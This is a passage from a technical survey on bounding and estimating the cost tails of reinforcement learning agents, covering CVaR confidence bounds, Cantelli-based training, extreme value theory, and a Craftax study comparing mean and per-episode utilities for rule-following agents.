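For tests with a mixture of costs, many confidence bounds start from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above any cost level is greater than the share in the sample by at most

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

and this holds for all cost levels at once. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, used it to derive an upper bound on CVaR. Let Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Z_N be the test costs in order, and let Z_{N+1} = b be the largest possible cost. For δ up to 0.5, the bound is

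$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le b-\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Z_{i+1}-Z_i)\Big(\frac iN-s-(1-\alpha)\Big)^+ .$$

With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, s is 0.122. The last bracket in the sum is then 1 − 0.122 − 0.9, which is negative, so every term is zero and the bound equals b. The test costs do not affect the bound until s falls below 0.1, which takes 150 episodes.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give the bound in a form that is easier to interpret. When s is less than α,

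$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{s}{\alpha}\,b+\Big(1-\frac{s}{\alpha}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-s},$$

where the hat marks the estimate from the test. The bound assumes that a share s of all episodes has the largest possible cost, and fills the rest of the tail with the costliest test episodes. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) presents the same form in work on planning with incomplete information. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to mean performance by replacing the best results in the sample with the worst possible value. It uses a two-sided band, so at 95% confidence it replaces 14 results out of 100.

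The upper bound therefore depends heavily on b, the largest possible cost. With 1,000 cost-free episodes, the upper bound on CVaR_0.1 is 387 if b is 1,000, but 39 if b is 100. The original 2019 paper stated that its upper bound did not depend on b. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this, explaining that the bound does not depend on the lowest possible cost.

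An earlier bound, which Brown published in 2007, adds a fixed margin to the estimated CVaR. If costs lie between a and b, the margin is

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha N}}.$$

For the robot, 100 episodes give a margin of 1,431, more than the full range of costs. Brown's bound also requires a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to agents with many zero-cost episodes. Its margin grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α, so it can be tighter when α is very small. At α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the 2019 bound is always tighter.

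In *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020) instead constructed a variable whose mean equals the CVaR, so that bounds for means apply. Their bound is tighter when the estimated CVaR is small. They developed it for models chosen by a learning algorithm, but it also covers a single fixed policy. The next table compares the 95% upper bounds on CVaR_0.1 after a test with no cost, when the largest possible cost is 1,000.

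| Cost-free episodes | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Mhammedi and colleagues | Zero-failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 342 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 35 | 3 |
| Episodes for a bound of 25 | about 240,000 | about 14,200 | 1,197 |

The DKW bound does so badly here because it allows the same error s at every cost level, even though a sample share near 0 or 1 varies much less than one near a half. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this criticism and considers the Berk–Jones statistic as an alternative. It adds that both remain conservative because neither is designed for the risk measure of interest.

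Budde and colleagues point out that researchers can derive intervals for quantiles and CVaR from the same DKW band without dividing the permitted error among them, so a tester can choose α after seeing the results. They implemented this in a simulation tool and tried it on three standard models. For one, a model of collecting coupons, the interval for the mean of the lowest 30% of outcomes narrowed from 4.56 to 10.14 after 100 runs to 7.28 to 9.21 after 1,000. In a safety test, the lower end of the distribution is the easier one to bound, because costs cannot fall below zero.

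### Costs without a known maximum

A time limit gives the robot's cost an obvious maximum, but energy use or contact force may have none. Researchers then have to assume something about how quickly high costs become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the probability of a high cost falls at least about as fast as for a Gaussian or an exponential distribution. The paper needs no such assumption for VaR, because VaR does not depend on how far the worst episodes go beyond it.

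Their one-sided CVaR result limits only the probability that the estimate is too high. It can therefore help to show that a policy is unsafe, but it does not guard against an estimate that is too low, which is the dangerous error in a safety test. Its constants also depend on the distribution near VaR, which a tester would not normally know.

Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019) derived two-sided bounds for Gaussian and exponential costs in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*. The probability of a given error falls exponentially with N in these bounds, but only with √N in an earlier bound for tails no heavier than Gaussian. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends the theory to heavy-tailed costs, using an estimator that truncates extreme observations and requiring a known limit on the average of some power of the cost (a bounded moment).

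### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap doesn't require a maximum cost or an explicit assumption about the tail. A researcher draws N episodes from the test with replacement, recalculates CVaR, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. These intervals are usually much narrower than the guaranteed bounds, but a resample can contain only costs that the test produced, so a test with no costs gives an interval from zero to zero.

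With 20 episodes and α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate from each bootstrap resample is the highest cost in that resample, so the upper end of the interval cannot exceed the highest cost in the original test. If costs are exponentially distributed, that highest cost reaches the true CVaR_0.05 in only 31% of tests, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true value in at least 69% of them. The bootstrap is more reasonable when the tail contains dozens of episodes and a rarer, much worse kind of failure is unlikely.

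### Limits from the mean and standard deviation

Cantelli's inequality draws on every episode instead of only the worst ones. If episode cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below the budget, then

$$P(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most α if

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\le d.$$

The left-hand side of this condition is also an upper limit on CVaR_α. The 90-and-10 robot has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the limit for α = 0.1 is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, which equals its CVaR. For most distributions, the limit is higher than the CVaR.

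Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this condition to train agents with a low over-budget probability. Their argument concerns relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true quantity. A relative variance of 1 means that the typical error is as large as the quantity itself. If p is the over-budget probability, α the permitted probability (the paper's ε) and f the share of episodes with any cost, the relative variances are proportional to:

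- 1/(pN) for a count of over-budget episodes,
- 1/(αN) for CVaR,
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition.

The first rate follows from the variance of the share of over-budget episodes in a sample, which is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pN). A probability of 1% estimated from 100 episodes therefore has a relative standard deviation of about 100%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 10,000 episodes. The Cantelli condition avoids this problem if nearly every episode has some cost, but it loses its advantage over CVaR if costs are so rare that f is no greater than α.

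The rates apply to both the value of a constraint and its gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy. The value of CVaR can be an exception if costs have a fixed maximum, because CVaR then approaches VaR as α shrinks, and the relative variance of the value can fall to zero. The relative variance of the gradient cannot fall to zero, so the case against CVaR at small α is stronger for training than for testing.

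The Cantelli rate also assumes that costs do not vary too much among costly episodes. Consider a robot that incurs a cost of 20 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Every episode has a cost, so f is 1. The rare disaster accounts for 71% of the average squared cost, but a test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of missing it. A test that misses it gives a standard deviation of zero and a Cantelli limit of 20. The inequality holds for the true mean and standard deviation, but estimates from a test can miss a rare disaster, just as a tail average can.

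### What the Cantelli agents achieved

Tangri and Calliess's training method, Canary, modifies constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. Canary adds the episode's running total of cost to what the agent observes, so that the average squared cost can be written as a sum over steps. Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how badly an update can violate the Cantelli condition. The bound grows to infinity as the cost discount factor approaches 1. The experiments used a factor of 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

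The experiments covered three tasks, with 30 training runs per method and a 2% limit on the probability of going over budget. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot should move forwards quickly without using too much energy, and the budget is 150. PointGoal is a new implementation of the familiar robot task, with a budget of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 each time it visits an icy tile, with a budget of 5.5.

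The comparison included four methods. PPO had no constraint, CPO constrained the share of over-budget episodes, and CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrained CVaR. Each cell in the table gives the over-budget probability, the share of runs within the 2% limit, and the return.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
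| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest over-budget probability on every task, but on PointGoal CVaR-CPO had as many runs within the limit. Canary's return was about two-thirds of CVaR-CPO's on EcoAnt and PointGoal, and less than a tenth of PPO's, though CVaR-CPO's return on PointGoal varied widely between runs. Because Canary's return was so much lower, the results do not show whether it uses its permitted risk better or attempts less of the task.

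The figures are averages over the second half of training, while the policies were still changing, so they do not describe the tail of any finished policy. To separate real changes in the policies from sampling error, Tangri and Calliess divided this period into 12 blocks and calculated the variance of the over-budget probability p between blocks. They then subtracted the variance that a fixed policy would show by chance, p(1 − p)/n for a block of n episodes. Canary's over-budget probability fluctuated least on all three tasks. CPO's was also steady on EcoAnt, but it settled at 3%, so none of its runs met the limit.

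Measurements on IcyLake agreed with the predicted rates. As the permitted probability fell, relative variance grew for the over-budget count and CVaR but stayed level for the Cantelli condition. CPPO failed on this task with all 12 settings the researchers tried. CVaR-CPO came much closer to the limit, so the noise in CVaR does not by itself prevent learning.

Canary is cautious because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. For a limit of 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run met this condition on average over the second half of training, yet 56 of the 60 runs stayed within the 2% limit. Most runs met the condition only on IcyLake (22 of 30). In a separate IcyLake experiment with 500 runs and a budget of 15, the over-budget probability settled between a quarter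 and a half of the permitted level.

### Why a Gaussian fit fails

Assuming that episode costs are Gaussian would remove the need for such wide margins, but Tangri and Calliess found that this assumption greatly understates the risk. On EcoAnt, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian distribution puts the probability of exceeding it at around one in a billion, but the observed rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, where the budget was 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian estimate was too low by a factor of about 30,000. Cantelli's inequality gives about 2.6% for EcoAnt and 3.8% for PointGoal, which are too high by factors of roughly 13 and 3.5.

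The error is smaller for CVaR_0.1, which depends less on the extreme tail. The Gaussian formula, μ + 1.755σ, gives 63 instead of 100 for the 90-and-10 robot, and 2.8m instead of 3.3m for exponential costs with mean m. Some training methods, including WCSAC, nevertheless model cost as Gaussian.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory makes an assumption only about the shape of the tail. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) recommends it for cases where a small sample leaves too few observations in the tail. The usual procedure is to choose a fairly high cost u, collect the amounts by which episodes exceed it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. Under this distribution, an episode that passes u exceeds it by more than z with probability

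$$\Big(1+\frac{\xi z}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale β determines the size of typical excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential. A negative ξ means that costs have a maximum, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail. If a share ζ of episodes exceeds u, and α is smaller than ζ,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{\beta+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi},$$

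provided that ξ is below 1. If it is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite.

Suppose 20 of 100 test episodes have costs above 30, exceeding it by 15 on average. The plain estimate of CVaR_0.01 would be the highest cost, while the estimate from the fitted distribution uses all 20 excesses. With the average excess held at 15, the fitted CVaR_0.01 is 79 for ξ = −0.2, 90 for ξ = 0 and 118 for ξ = 0.3. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error of its estimate from 20 excesses is about 0.22, so the data could easily be consistent with all three values.

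A high threshold u leaves few excesses, while a low one includes ordinary episodes that may not follow the Pareto shape. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) automates the choice of u with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and uses the resulting CVaR estimates to train agents.

The method also assumes that the worst episodes are more extreme versions of the moderately bad ones. That is plausible when a robot crosses more or fewer hazards depending on the layout, but not when it normally spends up to 60 steps in hazards and occasionally gets stuck for the whole episode. If the test contains no such episode, the curve is fitted without any data on getting stuck.

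### When importance sampling saves episodes

Importance sampling needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the tester has to know which conditions are dangerous. In the earlier example, the robot goes over budget only in the rare cluttered layouts, and the overall probability of this is 0.2%. With N random test episodes, the estimate of that probability has a relative variance of 499/N. Importance sampling that mostly chooses cluttered layouts reduces this to 4.6/N, so it needs about a hundredth of the episodes for the same accuracy.

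If the robot also goes over budget in 0.1% of open layouts, random testing becomes more precise than the weighted estimate. The relative variance of the weighted estimate becomes about 1,100/N, compared with 333/N for random testing, because the rare failures in open layouts have large weights. About 90% of 1,000-episode searches miss these failures, and their apparent relative error of only 7% is misleadingly low.

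## Violations that good episodes cannot offset

Estimating a tail takes many more test episodes than estimating a mean, so testers need a reason to go to the trouble. The usual reason is that good episodes cannot make up for certain harms. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, make this argument for agents that have to follow ethical rules:

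1. Good conduct in one episode does not undo harm done in another.
2. A mean lets clean episodes offset bad ones.
3. The mean is therefore the wrong test for such harms.

Medicine has clear cases in which good results for some patients do not make up for harm to others. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild ones. The average results across patients may look excellent, but each patient has only one course of treatment and would probably be unhappy with it.

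### Irreversible harms can still add up

The argument needs a further premise, because irreversible harms can still add up. Suppose each unit of cost is one animal killed. Over 100 episodes, the 90-and-10 robot kills 1,000 animals, and the steady robot, which has a cost of 20 in every episode, kills 2,000. All of these deaths are irreversible, yet the robot that kills fewer animals has the lower mean cost.

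Mean episode cost is an inadequate measure of safety if harm is not proportional to cost. For example, a toxic substance may be harmless up to some dose and dangerous above it. The mean is also inadequate if the limit applies to each episode separately, as when each episode involves a different patient who is entitled to safe treatment. The fact that a harm is irreversible does not by itself establish either condition.

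The choice between mean and tail metrics matters when the cost budget is above zero and someone has to decide how the permitted violations may be distributed. It hardly matters for an absolute ban. Costs are never negative, so a policy whose true mean cost is zero has no costly episodes to offset.

People have long disagreed about whether large harms deserve extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on risk, compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone minimising expected deaths must prefer the second risk. Critics of this rule think it can be reasonable to prefer the first, taking special care to avoid disasters.

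Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm. An FN-curve plots how often a hazardous system is expected to cause accidents with at least N deaths, and some regulators require the curve to stay below a fixed line. Evans and Verlander object that such criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

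That recommendation is compatible with the critics' concern. A tester who thinks an episode with a cost of 200 is more than ten times as bad as one with a cost of 20 can convert each cost into a measure of harm and average the harm. This average differs from the mean cost that benchmarks report.

### Costs that can be traded between episodes

Energy saved in one episode can be used in another, so offsetting is legitimate for energy. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose servers process large numbers of videos every day, and which cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency. Singh and colleagues also accept this kind of offsetting and say that the mean is the correct target for a power or bandwidth budget.

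A tail test can reject the better agent when good episodes can offset bad ones. Suppose the budget is 25 units of energy per episode. One robot uses 10 units in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its CVaR_0.1 is 100 and it fails. Another uses 25 in every episode, so its CVaR_0.1 is 25 and it passes, even though over 1,000 episodes it uses 25,000 units and the first robot uses about 19,000. An agent trained to pass the tail test might also have to give up reward to avoid high-energy episodes that do no particular harm.

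Even with energy, savings in some episodes can offset high use in others only within limits. If the robot has to finish each episode on one battery charge, an episode that needs 100 units fails no matter how little energy the others use.

### Two orders of averaging

The difference between the two kinds of test can be stated exactly. Let h(c) be 1 if a cost c exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Applying h to the average cost gives the usual test of a constrained agent, and averaging h over episodes gives the over-budget probability:

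$$h\big(\mathbb{E}[C]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[h(C)\big]=P(C>d).$$

For the 90-and-10 robot with a budget of 25, these are 0 and 0.1.

Researchers who study agents with several objectives collect an episode's totals, such as its return and its cost, in a vector G, and use a utility function u to turn the vector into a single score. They can average the totals over episodes and then apply u, which gives the scalarised expected returns (SER), u(E[G]), or apply u to each episode's totals and then average the scores, which gives the expected scalarised returns (ESR), E[u(G)].

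SER and ESR are equal if u is a weighted sum. Otherwise they can rank policies differently, as in an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. One action leads to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always leads to (1, 1), and the utility is the product of the two rewards. The risky action has expected rewards of (1.5, 1.5), so its SER score is 2.25, compared with 1 for the safe action. But one of the risky action's rewards is zero in every episode, so its ESR score is 0, while the safe action's is still 1.

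The survey recommends SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when there are few episodes or each one serves a different person. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the cases in between, where the objective depends on the average of n episodes. For a budget shared by n episodes, the probability of exceeding it is

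$$\mathbb{E}\Big[h\Big(\frac{C_1+\dots+C_n}{n}\Big)\Big].$$

For n = 1, the probability that n episodes together exceed their shared budget is the over-budget probability. As n grows, it approaches zero if the mean is below the per-episode budget and one if the mean is above it. For the robot with uneven energy use, it is 10% for one episode, 26% for ten, 2% for 100 and practically zero for 1,000. It rises between one and ten episodes because two high-energy episodes out of ten are enough to exceed the shared budget. The mean is therefore a good test for this robot when hundreds of episodes draw on the same supply, but a poor one when only ten do.

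Mutti and colleagues prove that if an agent is trained for the average over infinitely many episodes but evaluated on only n, the resulting loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof requires a continuous function, so it does not cover the yes-or-no budget test h. They also list constrained reinforcement learning among the problems for which n makes no difference, which is true when the constraint limits expected cost but not when it limits the cost of each episode.

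CVaR is closely related to ESR. For a fixed threshold η, the average excess E[(C − η)⁺] is an expected score per episode. But the best η for CVaR depends on the policy being evaluated, so CVaR is not quite an expected utility.

Training on a per-episode score is harder than training on a weighted sum. Most algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the expected value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility of the episode's total does not split this way. The agent must therefore track its running total, as it does when training under a CVaR constraint.

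### Limits on steps, episodes and people

A utility can also apply to each time step before summation, which suits harms such as injury in a collision. Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require limits on several timescales. Exposure to a toxic substance, for example, can cause harm through a high dose in one day, a high total over a month or a high average over years.

In one numerical example, three employees share three tasks for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees' skills reduce the dose they receive by 75%, 60% and 20%. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units per day and 400 per month. Training on the utility of each month's totals produced a schedule that kept all three employees near the monthly threshold, though they sometimes exceeded the daily one. Training on the utility of the expected totals protected the two more skilled employees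 and gave the third the most exposure.

Training on daily utility favoured keeping each employee on the task that suited their skill. Mertens and colleagues describe the employees as safe under this policy, but the most skilled one would receive about 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 units per day. This is within the daily threshold but adds up to 525 units per month, well above the monthly threshold.

Combining all three timescales did not protect everyone either. The resulting policy mostly assigned the least skilled employee to the most toxic task, giving that employee an average dose of 0.8 × 70 = 56 units per day. Each of the three utilities adds up the employees' scores, so low exposure for two of them can compensate for high exposure for the third. A per-episode utility prevents good episodes from offsetting bad ones, but one person's low exposure can still offset another's high exposure within an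 episode unless the utility rules that out.

### Policies with the same average behaviour

A policy's occupancy measure is the expected number of times per episode that it takes each action in each state:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\nu_\pi(s,a).$$

Mean cost and mean return are therefore both linear in the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same mean cost and mean return, whatever the rule and the reward, so no weighted sum of such means can distinguish them.

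Two policies with the same occupancy measure can still have different cost tails, because the measure does not record which visits happened in the same episode. Suppose an agent can violate a rule at each step of a ten-step episode. Under one policy, it tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to violate the rule at all ten steps or at none. Under the other, it decides by a new coin toss at every step. Both policies have a 50% chance of a violation at each step, so they share an occupancy measure and have a mean cost of 5.

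The policy that tosses once has a cost of 10 in half of its episodes, so its CVaR_0.1 is 10. For the policy that tosses repeatedly, an average of 1 in every 1,024 episodes has a cost of 10, 10 have a cost of 9, and 45 have a cost of 8. These make up 5.5% of episodes, and the rest of the worst tenth have a cost of 7, so the CVaR_0.1 is about 7.7. With a budget of 8, this policy is tail-safe and exceeds the budget in 1.1% of episodes, whereas the policy that tosses once exceeds it in half.

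The policy that tosses once needs memory to store the result. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In the paper's example, one policy repeats an action exactly n times and then ends the episode. Its counterpart has a fixed chance of ending the episode at every step, so the number of repetitions varies but still averages n. If each repetition costs 1, the CVaR_0.1 is n for the original policy and about 3.3n for its counterpart when n is large.

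Two memoryless policies that behave differently in the states they visit have different occupancy measures. They can still have the same mean cost and mean return, since these reduce the measure to two numbers. Comparing policies by those means alone can therefore miss a difference in the tail, whether or not the policies have memory.

### Three rules in a survival game

Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters in Craftax, a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores randomly generated levels. They added three rules, each meant to forbid something that earns points:

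- No Killing forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability allows eight units of wood per episode and counts each further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training an agent to follow a rule. The simplest subtracts 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after the first or fourth violation. Another multiplies the 10-point penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty until mean cost meets a budget, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode.

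The remaining method trains on a utility of each episode's totals. For an episode with a return of R and v violations, the utility with a budget of k is

$$u=\frac{R}{1+e^{-12\,(k+0.5-v)}}-v.$$

The fraction is close to R while v is within the budget and close to zero once v exceeds it. With k = 1 and a return of 30, the utility is 30 with no violations, about 29 with one and about −2 with two. The first violation therefore lowers the utility by about 1 point and the second by about 31. Singh and colleagues chose this preference. It does not follow from the permanence of death, since the first death is as permanent as the second. A strict version tolerates no violations and subtracts 10 points for each.

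At each step, the agent's reward is the change in u since the previous step. These changes add up to the episode's utility, so an ordinary learning algorithm can optimise it. The agent also observes its running totals of reward and penalties.

The study comprises 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting. In testing, a detector counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode, so every agent faced the same conditions. It counted every kill, whereas the game's achievement records include only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode and so would not distinguish an agent that killed ten cows from one that killed a single cow. Each setting had about 2,400 completed test episodes across its three runs.

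### Similar means and different tails

All four methods lay along the same frontier when mean return was plotted against mean violation rate. On No Killing, adding the per-episode agents increased the area under the frontier by only 6%. Theory partly explains this result, since both means are linear in the occupancy measure and a per-episode method therefore cannot do better on them than the best methods that optimise a weighted sum. It could still have done worse, so its closeness to the frontier is an experimental finding.

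The table compares agents on No Killing. The figure after each method is its weight or budget.

| Agent | Mean return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with any violation | Episodes with more than one | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode utility, 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

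The paper's two tables give different values for the share of episodes with any violation. The first gives 0.48 for the per-episode agent and leaves the other agents' cells blank. The second gives 0.56 for the per-episode agent and 0.48 for the Lagrangian agent. The second is probably right, because the per-episode agent has slightly more violations per step than the Lagrangian agent but rarely commits two in an episode, so its violations must be spread over more episodes. The reported standard deviations also fit the second table's values better. The 0.48 in the first table therefore seems to be the Lagrangian agent's value, entered in the wrong row.

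With this correction, the per-episode agent looks slightly worse than the Lagrangian agent on two of the measures, the rate of violations per step and the number of episodes with a violation. Its advantage is that it almost never commits a second violation.

The CVaR figures follow almost entirely from the shares of episodes with more than one violation. More than half of the per-episode agent's episodes contain a violation, so the worst tenth consists of the 0.4% with two violations and another 9.6% with one:

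$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.004\times 2+0.096\times 1}{0.1}=1.04.$$

For the Lagrangian agent, CVaR_0.1 would be 1.13 if 1.3% of episodes had two violations and the other 8.7% in the worst tenth had one. A few episodes with three violations raise it to the reported 1.14. For the fixed-weight agent, 12.1% of episodes have two violations and 1.7% have three or more, so every episode in the worst tenth has at least two. If none had more than three, CVaR_0.1 would be 2.17, close to the reported 2.20.

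The difference between 1.04 and 1.14 thus comes from about 9 episodes in 1,000. In 2,400 test episodes, the per-episode agent had more than one violation about 10 times and the Lagrangian agent about 31 times. Singh and colleagues report a t-statistic of about 5.5 for the difference in CVaR. With three runs per method, that corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.02, so the difference is probably real, though small.

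The Lagrangian agent had more than one violation in only 1.3% of episodes, so there was little tail to remove. If an average of 0.5 violations per episode occurred at random, about 9% of episodes would have more than one. The agent's rate seems to be lower because only the first kill is worth much. When Singh and colleagues raised the per-episode budget from one violation to two and then four, mean return did not improve (34.15, 34.00 and 33.24), while CVaR_0.1 rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. A task that rewarded repeated killing would be a harder test of both methods.

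The fixed-weight agent has a much larger tail, but the comparison is less even. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to this agent because its return is higher, at 35.3. But agents on this frontier earn more by violating more, so a higher return makes a larger tail likely. Another fixed weight had a return of 32.9 and a CVaR_0.1 of 1.18. Linear interpolation between the two gives a tail of about 1.7 at a return of 34.2, which is still well above 1.04 but reduces the apparent gap by more than a third.

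None of these agents is tail-safe for a budget of one violation, since even the lowest CVaR_0.1, 1.04, exceeds 1. When costs are small whole numbers and at least a tenth of episodes reach the budget, a single over-budget episode pushes the estimated CVaR_0.1 above the budget. For the per-episode agent, the 0.4% probability of exceeding the budget describes compliance better than CVaR_0.1 does.

### The other two rules

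The differences on Sustainability were larger. At a mean return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had a CVaR_0.1 of 1.14, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did in 55%.

The figures for the per-episode agent cannot all come from one pool of episodes. If 10% of episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least 2. The figures could instead be averages over training runs. For example, one run might have two violations in 30% of its episodes, giving a CVaR_0.1 of 2, while the other two runs never have more than one violation per episode and each have a CVaR_0.1 of about 0.7. The average CVaR_0.1 would then be 1.14, but the pooled value would be 2. Such uneven runs are plausible because one Sustainability run did collapse. Even a pooled value of 2 would be well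 below the Lagrangian agent's 3.73.

It is less clear that the budget produced this advantage. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and the utility subtracted 1 point for it, so the agent had little reason to use even the violation it was allowed. On No Killing, a violation was worth about 2.5 points. Wood is also a questionable example of a harm that cannot be offset. If many episodes shared a forest, the damage would depend on the total harvest, so the mean would be the right measure.

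The Proportional Force rule did not test the training methods, because the unconstrained agent broke it only 1.4 times in 100,000 steps. It did reveal a weakness in a variant that replaces the formula for u with a neural network fitted to ranked pairs of episodes. No episode in the network's training data had more than one violation of this rule, and at high returns the network scored episodes with three violations higher than episodes with one. The resulting agent lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer.

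### What caused the difference, and what it cost

Unlike the other agents, the per-episode agents observed their running totals, which might have caused the smaller tail. To check, Singh and colleagues gave the same observations to agents trained with a fixed weight. On No Killing, such an agent had a return of 32.5 and a CVaR_0.1 of 1.12, close to the ordinary fixed-weight agent's 32.9 and 1.18.

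This control did not reach the return of 34.2 used in the main comparison. It still supports the paper's explanation, because the per-episode agent earned a higher return and had a smaller tail. The result also agrees with theory, since an agent that receives the same penalty for every violation has no reason to act on its running total. The experiment does not show how well the per-episode utility would work without the extra observations.

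Following the rules strictly lowered returns substantially for every method. On No Killing, the unconstrained agent had a return of 37.1 and killed at least one protected creature in 95% of episodes. The strictest agents had returns of about 31 to 32 and killed almost none. With a budget of one violation, the per-episode agent scored 2.90 ± 1.06 points below the unconstrained agent, and the Lagrangian agent scored 2.72 ± 1.70 below it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the smaller tail did not lower the return further, but the intervals are so wide that a reduction of a point or more could have gone unnoticed.

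Discounting adds further uncertainty. The step-by-step rewards add up to the episode's utility only without discounting, but the main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. The resulting mismatch shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points, more than the differences between the agents in the main comparison.

The tests may also have missed some bad episodes. Each trained agent ran in 64 copies of the game for a fixed 4,096 steps, and only completed episodes counted. This left out up to 192 unfinished episodes per setting, about 7% of those started. These would tend to be long episodes, which offer more chances for a second violation. Only 0.4% of the per-episode agent's counted episodes went over budget, so a few more could change that share noticeably.

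All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting. The study included no agent trained to limit CVaR. Singh and colleagues suggest adding one, along with an agent that has a hard budget like Sauté RL's. Without them, the experiment cannot show whether the per-episode utility controls the tail better than methods designed for that purpose.

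## The worst episodes of agents trained on mean cost

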